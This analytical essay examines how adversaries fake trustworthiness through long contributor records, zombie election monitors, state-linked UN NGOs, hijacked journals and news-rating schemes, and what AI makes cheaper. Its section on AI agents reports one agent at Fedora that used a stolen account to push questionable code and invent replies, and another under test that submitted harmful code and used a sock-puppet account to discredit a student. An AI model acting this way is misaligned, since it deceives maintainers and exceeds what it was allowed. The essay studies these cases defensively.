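Suppose an adversary spends *m* dollars a month on honest-looking work, after subtracting anything the work earns. After *T* months, it has a chance *s* of reaching a position worth *b* dollars to abuse. Leaving aside any penalty, building the record pays when

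*s* × *b* > *m* × *T*.

The table uses invented prices and assumes that half of all attempts succeed. A part-time programmer costs $5,000 a month, and AI with some human supervision costs $500.

| Who does the work | Building time | Total cost | Expected profit from a $50,000 prize | Expected profit from a $1 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 28 months | $140,000 | −$115,000 | $360,000 |
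| Programmer | 6 months | $30,000 | −$5,000 | $470,000 |
| AI | 28 months | $14,000 | $11,000 | $486,000 |
| AI | 6 months | $3,000 | $22,000 | $497,000 |

An adversary that values the prize at $1 million profits in every row, so it did not need AI. Access to large numbers of computers is probably worth at least that much to a state. AI matters more for the $50,000 prize, which is worth pursuing only in the last two rows. By making the work cheaper, AI therefore brings in ordinary criminals who could not previously afford to wait.

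For someone like Blanchard, *m* may be zero or even negative, because publishers pay for the work that builds the record. Faking a record can then be worthwhile even if the prize is only one more fee.

A reputation deters its owner from fraud only if they want to keep it. A freelancer who expects a good name to bring in $3,000 a month for another ten years would lose up to $360,000 by ruining it with one fraud. An adversary with no interest in the trade loses nothing by doing the same, however long its record.

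### AI agents with contributor records

By 2026, AI agents were contributing to open-source software under their own names. One called Kai Gritun sent improvements to well-known projects while advertising paid help with OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. The security company Socket, which had also worked on the fake-star study, called this "reputation farming", but the contributions were harmless and human reviewers had accepted them. An agent can therefore earn the harmless early part of a record like Jia Tan's, though this case isn't evidence that anyone planned to abuse it.

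A case at Fedora in May 2026 did more damage. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a report by the Linux news site LWN.net, describes an agent that reassigned bug reports, invented unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Fedora's installer. Other projects also accepted some of its changes. The agent used a contributor's account that had been active since 2016, according to The Context (2026), and the account's owner told Fedora that someone had stolen his login details. If so, stolen login details were enough to give the agent a ten-year record.

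The case mainly shows that Fedora protected its accounts badly, so The Context goes too far in concluding that checks on identity will fail. One contributor recalled that Fedora discussed compulsory two-step logins after the XZ attack but only added a weak statement to its documentation. A second login step makes an old record harder to steal, though it doesn't make the record better evidence of good intentions.

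An AI agent can also invent supporters, as Jia Tan apparently did. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that in July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted harmful code to a real project, then used a second account to discredit a student who had warned the maintainer.

None of these agents spent years earning trust and then abused it. But such an attempt would look like ordinary good work until the abuse began, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody is trying.

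### Calendar time and other people's attention

A language model can write 28 months' worth of contributions in a day, but it can't add them to last year's mailing-list archive. When a third party records the dates, an adversary that wants a two-year record has to start two years early or take over an existing one. But a source can put any date on its own website.

Checking is also slow because it takes other people's time. Jia Tan could write changes faster than Collin could review them, and the invented complainants complained about this. The Context describes a maintainer who bans AI contributions and admits that the ban works mainly by keeping submissions few enough for him to discuss each one at length. If AI multiplies the submissions, reviewers have to spend less time on each or turn more people away, and the easiest way to turn people away is to refuse newcomers.

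Waiting is a small burden for an adversary that can build many records at once. The $140,000 that the table gives for one programmer could instead pay for ten AI-built records for 28 months. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because records under common control may share habits or helpers, and an investigator who exposes one can look for the rest. The fake-star study found its largest group of suspicious stars by looking for accounts that acted together.

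Outside checking fails when nobody has tested the source on the question that matters. Suppose a reliable source's claims hold up 95% of the time and a careless forger's 70% of the time. If somebody checks 20 of a source's claims and all of them hold up, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.70)²⁰, or about 450, which is very strong evidence that the source isn't the careless forger. But a patient adversary's claims also hold up 95% of the time until the day it cheats. The likelihood ratio between a reliable source and that adversary is 1, no matter how many claims somebody checks before that day.

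Collin's reviews were good evidence that Jia Tan could program, but they could not show what Jia Tan would do with unsupervised access. Similarly, a local news site could report road closures and council meetings accurately for two years and then publish one false story just before an election. Its earlier accuracy would not show that it could be trusted on the election, because it had no reason to lie about road closures. A more useful test is how the site reported events that embarrassed its owners or the politicians they support.

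A model could apply some of these distinctions if its search software supplied the information. It could look for corrections and removed articles under a byline, and count how many organisations had checked the work rather than how many had published it. If six publications had each skipped the fact-check, the count would be zero. But few outlets disclose how they checked a particular article, so the model would often have to treat the count as unknown.

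Open-source maintainers face the same problem, since a trusted contributor may now submit code that an AI wrote. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that reputation cannot fully replace evidence about the particular change, and that riskier changes should require more evidence. A model following this approach would use a source's record to choose between pages when little depends on the answer, and would look for documents or independent witnesses when a familiar source makes a surprising claim that would benefit that source.

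## Low-quality election monitors and third-party accreditation

A source without a track record can gain credibility if an outside body vouches for it. Governments seek this endorsement when they invite foreign observers to their elections. Citizens can't watch the count at every polling station, so many rely on the observers' verdict. Some governments now invite observers who will praise a flawed election.

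### Two verdicts on one election

Ten organisations monitored Azerbaijan's parliamentary election on 9 February 2020. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, published a ten-page report that called the election competitive, open and free. GUAM, a smaller regional organisation, said the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

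An observer's praise is informative only if the observer would have been less likely to praise a worse election, so counting these verdicts as two in favour and one against can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict observer praises 90% of fair elections and 20% of flawed ones, while a compliant observer praises 95% of both. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 from the strict observer and 1 from the compliant one. If the strict observer criticises an election, the ratio is 10% divided by 80%, or 0.125. A reader who started at even odds should then put the chance that the election was fair at 11%, however many compliant observers praised it.

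Strict observers also make mistakes. International observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's 2017 presidential election before the country's Supreme Court annulled it for not being transparent and verifiable enough, according to The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018).

### The spread of zombie monitors

Political scientists use the terms "low-quality monitors" and "zombie monitors" for observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) list more than 100 such organisations in the supporting information for *Zombies Ahead*. Their data cover 141 organisations and 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of these elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed about the same.

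A low-quality mission may consist of a few people who arrive for election day and visit hardly any polling stations. Some missions praise the vote before the polls close. Many of the organisations have respectable names and recruit former politicians, and some copy wording from one another's standards and reports.

Bush and colleagues found that ties to Russia predicted invitations to low-quality monitors more consistently than autocracy did. With other factors at their averages, a country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting a low-quality monitor, compared with 60% for a country that sent a quarter of its exports there. Ties to China made no detectable difference. The researchers found only limited support for the idea that autocrats invite these monitors to make rigged elections look clean, since they estimate that countries in the middle of the democracy scale are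 the most likely hosts.

Russia had a reason to supply such monitors, because OSCE observers often criticised elections in post-Soviet countries, including Russia. The CIS adopted its own framework for observing elections in 2002, and Russia promoted new organisations that issued similar reports. Over the next few years, protesters brought down several governments in the region after OSCE observers had condemned their elections, which made the danger to the others plainer. The trade figures are correlations, so they can't show that Russian pressure caused any particular invitation, but they fit this history well.

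Voters often can't tell which observers are strict. In a study in Tunisia, Bush and Prather found that observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, raised trust in an election more than observers from the EU or the US did. Low-quality monitors can also help a government without convincing many people. Morrison and colleagues found that protests are less likely after observers disagree about an election than after they all criticise it.

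### What endorsing the Declaration proves

Established observers tried to set themselves apart with a common standard. According to International IDEA's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), the UN's Electoral Assistance Division and the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American democracy-promotion organisation, initiated the work informally in 2001. The declaration commits its endorsers to detailed standards for honest observation, including public reports. Twenty-two organisations endorsed it at the UN on 27 October 2005. According to ACE Project, an online elections reference, they agreed that it would not be legally binding and would stay open to new endorsers indefinitely.

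NDI's *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* lists 54 endorsers as of 2024. Other organisations can join by notifying the Electoral Assistance Division. The endorsers meet regularly and can hold one another to account, but enforcement is limited. The list includes the Arab League, whose observers Bush and colleagues do not consider high-quality, and the West African regional body ECOWAS, whose member states usually stop it from releasing its final reports.

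Bush and colleagues measured quality in two ways: whether an organisation had endorsed the declaration, and whether it usually published final reports of at least three pages. Their totals let readers compare the two measures.

| | Usually publishes full reports | Reports mostly missing or very short |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the declaration | 20 | 14 |
| Did not endorse it | 8 | 99 |

Of the 28 organisations that usually publish full reports, 20 (71%) had endorsed the declaration, compared with 14 of the other 113 (12%). If publishing full reports is a fair proxy for serious work, endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 5.8 and non-endorsement has one of about 0.33.

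That ratio is high for a cue that takes almost no effort to produce. As with EV certificates, the ratio would probably fall if people began to rely on the cue, because low-quality monitors could send in their notices.

Some serious organisations have not endorsed the declaration, so judging by endorsement alone puts the Nordic Council and the UN's human rights office in the low-quality group in the supporting information. Organisations that rarely observe elections may not know about the declaration or see a need to endorse it.

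### Who accredits the accreditor

Anyone who relies on accreditation must decide whether to trust the accreditor instead of judging each source directly. This helps because one accreditor may cover thousands of sources, so it is worth investigating carefully. But the accreditor's own credentials usually come from another body. For example, AAM, an American media auditor, certifies news outlets under a standard called the Journalism Trust Initiative. ANAB, a national accreditation board, accredited AAM to do this under an international standard for certifying bodies. Each body further from the newsroom knows less about its journalism, and ANAB's approval covers how AAM certifies outlets, not whether their stories are true.

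The chain of accreditors has to end at a body that the reader trusts for other reasons, just as link analysis starts from a trusted seed set. If the reader accepts any accreditor, hostile sources can make up their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict accreditor admits 50% of reliable sources and 1% of hostile ones. A reliable source is then 50 times as likely as a hostile one to have its badge. If another 10% of hostile sources display a badge from an accreditor they made up, and the reader can't tell the badges apart, the ratio falls to 50/11, or about 4.5.

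An adversary can get past accreditation in four ways, which differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Case | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an accreditor | New election-monitoring organisations | Under $100 for a website and reports; about $15,000 to send five people to an election |
| Satisfy a lax accreditor | Government-linked groups at the UN | About $90,000 a year for each group |
| Capture or pressure a strict accreditor | A state's seat on the UN committee that screens applicants | No market price; requires a government's power |
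| Impersonate an accredited body | Hijacked scholarly journals | About $11 for an address, plus a copied website; often profitable |

The $15,000 assumes $3,000 per traveller. Some invented monitors spend less, because they have no physical headquarters and show little sign of activity. Russia's efforts have been more substantial. In 2018, people linked to the Russian government helped create AFRIC, an organisation that sent observers to elections in several African countries, including Zimbabwe and Mozambique.

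### Government-linked groups at the UN

Non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN can submit statements, speak at the Human Rights Council and hold events at its Geneva headquarters. The UN expects them to operate without government interference. In 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined all 106 of these organisations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

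In 46 of the organisations, senior figures also held government or party posts, and ten got more than half of their money from the state. ICIJ did not count an organisation merely because it had registered with the government, which every Chinese NGO must do. Three Chinese NGOs signed up to speak at the council in 2018. In 2024, 33 did so, about 300 times in total, and none of their statements criticised China.

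Chinese provincial and municipal governments have offered seminars and online tutorials on applying for the status since 2021. If a group employs two people at $3,000 a month each and sends two delegates to Geneva for three council sessions a year, at $3,000 per delegate per trip, it would cost $90,000 a year. All 59 groups would cost about $5.3 million a year. The true extra cost is probably lower, since many of the groups already existed for other purposes.

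China can also keep its critics out. It has had a seat on the committee that screens applications, and *China at the UN* (2021) argues that it misuses the seat to block independent groups. A question from a committee member automatically defers an application, according to ISHR (2025), a Geneva organisation that trains human rights activists. Consultative status may therefore have a likelihood ratio below 1 on human rights in China, since government-linked groups get help with their applications while independent ones face delays. It could still be useful evidence about an NGO that works on something no government wants to suppress.

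A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about the NGOs, but said that China had contributed constructively to global human rights governance. The UN human rights office told ICIJ that it could not start sorting "authentic" NGOs from "non-authentic" ones because the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. The objection about abuse is strong, since states that already use procedural questions against their critics would probably use an authenticity test the same way. But the UN could publish each group's funding and its leaders' government posts, and let readers judge authenticity for themselves.

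### Hijacked journals in Scopus

Scopus, the scholarly database that left out most of the suspicious citations in the Google Scholar study, covers only journals that its advisory board has approved. Criminals have got around the board by impersonating approved journals, copying their titles and registration numbers and charging authors to publish.

Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two ways to hijack a journal. Some hijackers build a fake website for an existing journal, often one that appears only in print or in a local language, so the fake may be the journal's only visible presence online. Others register a journal's web address after it expires. One group took over the address of the defunct *Russian Law Journal* and accepted hundreds of papers in unrelated fields. Web of Science, another selective database, then indexed them.

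Abalkina told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in research publishing, that her list of hijacked journals had passed 400 and was growing by 70 to 80 a year. Five different copies of the *Seybold Journal* have appeared.

Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, identified 67 hijacked journals that had entered Scopus since 2013. Scopus had indexed unauthorised papers from 44 of them, and its profiles for 34 linked to the hijackers' websites; 11 had both problems. In September 2023, 41 of the 67 were still compromising the database.

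Scopus covers more than 26,000 active journals, according to Library Learning Space, so those 41 are about 0.16% of the total. A Scopus listing therefore remains good evidence that a journal is genuine. But the number of hijacked journals understates the damage, because hijackers publish as many papers as they can sell. Retraction Watch's *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world’s leading databases* (2021) reports that Scopus indexed nearly 3,200 papers from one hijacked journal by mid-May 2021, compared with fewer than 100 under that title in each of the previous five years.

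Fees range from about $25 to $1,000 a paper, so 3,200 papers would bring in $80,000 to $3.2 million. Abalkina estimates that some hijackers with papers in Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months, which would require an average fee of about $310 at that volume. Even $80,000 is far more than it costs to register a web address and copy a website.

A reader can usually catch an invented accreditation by checking the accreditor's own list. That check fails when the list links to the impostor, as it did for the 34 journals. Software could flag journals whose Scopus link differs from the address in other registries, such as the ISSN Portal, which records journals' registration numbers. It could also flag a sudden jump from under 100 papers a year to thousands, without analyzing the papers' content.

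### Rating news sites and auditing newsrooms

Two large schemes offer readers an outside judgment of news sources. The rating company NewsGuard has its own journalists score news sites, while the Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, lets newsrooms apply for an audit.

| | NewsGuard | Journalism Trust Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Nine criteria, such as repeated false claims, corrections and disclosure of ownership | 130 criteria about how the newsroom works; no verdict on individual stories |
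| Who does the checking | NewsGuard's journalists | The outlet itself, then an outside auditor |
| Who pays | Readers ($4.95 a month), advertisers and AI companies | The outlet, at a price the auditor quotes; donors sometimes help |
| Result | A score from 0 to 100 | A certificate valid for two years |
| Coverage | 38,742 sources, including 12,765 websites | More than 2,600 outlets use the standard; more than 900 have published a self-assessment |
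| Search and AI users | AI developers are among its customers | Microsoft's Bing and the fact-checking app Ask Vera |

The figures for NewsGuard come mainly from its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the US government. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) gives the subscription price and mentions the AI companies.

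NewsGuard rates sites whether or not their owners want a rating, so a reader can distinguish a site that failed from one that nobody has examined. The Journalism Trust Initiative covers only outlets that apply, so a site without its certificate may have failed the audit or may never have applied.

The audit has the advantage that someone outside both the newsroom and the scheme checks the evidence. The Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ* says that neither the initiative nor Reporters Without Borders carries out audits, and that auditors must meet an international standard. But the outlet chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another when the certificate expires, so a lenient auditor might win more business. NewsGuard avoids this conflict of interest because most of its income comes from those who use its ratings.

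The self-assessment is much weaker evidence than the certificate. An outlet has to answer the mandatory questions before it can publish its "transparency report", but it can publish the report whatever its answers are. The basic questionnaire takes a couple of hours, so a hostile site could easily get a report on the initiative's website, and a model that relied only on the initiative's name might treat the report as a certificate.

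Even a certificate shows only that an outlet has suitable procedures and follows them. The criteria include fact-checking and editorial independence, so an auditor who applies them strictly should reject an openly state-run propaganda site. A patient adversary might still pass by behaving well until it chose to cheat, as Jia Tan did. The auditor's surveillance checks during the two years would probably come too late to stop it.

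Adversaries also have more reason to seek certification as it becomes more valuable. The Journalism Trust Initiative lists Bing among the platforms whose algorithms use its data. According to the initiative's FAQ, the EU's Media Freedom Act requires very large platforms to notify certified outlets before removing their content and to give them a fast appeal.

### Charges of bias and pressure on raters

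Conservatives in the US have long accused NewsGuard of favouring liberal outlets. The conservative Media Research Center has published studies in which liberal outlets tend to get higher scores. NewsGuard gave the website of the conservative television network Newsmax 20 points out of 100. In an Associated Press article that WTOP News republished, a Newsmax spokesman said that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill had started the company to take advertising away from conservative media.

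NewsGuard replies that it publishes its criteria and applies them regardless of politics. It points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC did, and the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher than the liberal Daily Beast. It also notes that Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it for defamation and lost.

Neither side's evidence establishes whether NewsGuard is biased against conservative outlets. A few pairs of outlets can't rule out an average bias, because NewsGuard chose the pairs. A lower average score for conservative outlets could reflect differences in how often outlets publish false claims or correct their mistakes. A better test would have raters score articles and corrections with the outlet's name and political content removed as far as possible, then compare those scores with NewsGuard's.

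The dispute has also become a test of how well a private rater can withstand government pressure. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since its founding in 2018. The FTC then approved the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, on terms that in effect barred the new company from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, alleging retaliation for its journalism. By then, its legal costs were nearly 30% of its revenue from services for advertisers.

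The FTC denies retaliating. It says it was investigating whether advertising boycotts broke competition law, and that it sent more than a dozen similar demands to others. It says the merger terms were meant to stop the new company from withholding advertising on political grounds. In April 2026 it dropped the demand for records after three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, a judge refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 6 October (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

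Nothing in these events suggests that NewsGuard changed a rating under pressure. But a government can weaken a rater without changing its ratings, because lost customers and legal fees leave it less money to rate sites. A government's complaint also doesn't show that the rater is honest, since biased raters attract complaints too.

*Blaming the Refs*, a draft paper, describes two strategies governments use to respond to criticism from election observers. They can attack the critics' honesty or competence, or invite compliant monitors to supply a competing verdict. Readers who rely on a single accreditor are vulnerable to both, so it is safer to consult several that don't share the same funders or answer to the same government.

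### What AI makes cheaper

Until 2020, low-quality monitors could often be identified because they published no report or a very short one. High-quality monitors' reports averaged 43 pages. A language model could now write a report of that length, about 30,000 tokens, for roughly 30 cents at $10 per million tokens. If Bush and colleagues repeated their study with reports from 2026, a three-page minimum would probably identify far fewer low-quality groups. They would have to check whether each report contained verifiable observations, such as which polling stations the observers visited and when.

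AI also makes it easier to invent an accreditor that looks established, with a code of conduct, a list of members and years of annual reports. Hijacked journals already fill their archives with AI-generated papers. An outlet preparing for an audit can use a model to write its editorial guidelines and corrections policy in minutes, so an auditor who only reads the documents would learn little. The auditor would have to choose some real complaints and check how the newsroom handled them.

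To get an invented accreditor on ANAB's list or a fake observer mission recognised by the OSCE, an adversary still has to satisfy, deceive or pressure people at those organisations, and readers can check their lists. A language model cannot secure that recognition by itself. It may help with the application, but it doesn't give the adversary the political power to block other applicants.

That power separates states from most other adversaries more than money does. The estimated $5.3 million a year for 59 UN groups is less than the roughly $7 million that the criminal group Sable Squirrel spent on old web addresses. But Sable Squirrel can't sit on a UN committee or ask a friendly government to invite its observers. A strict accreditor can therefore protect well against spam, even though its accreditation is weak evidence on a question that matters to a powerful state.

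Honest small outlets often have no accreditation. An audit requires money and staff time, although the Journalism Trust Initiative works with donors who fund workshops and mentoring for small newsrooms. About 900 outlets worldwide, including more than 300 in Africa, have published self-assessments. They are a small fraction of the world's news organisations, so the lack of a certificate is almost no evidence against a local newspaper. Search software could label each source as approved, rejected or never examined by an accreditor, so that the model doesn't treat an unexamined newspaper like one that failed.
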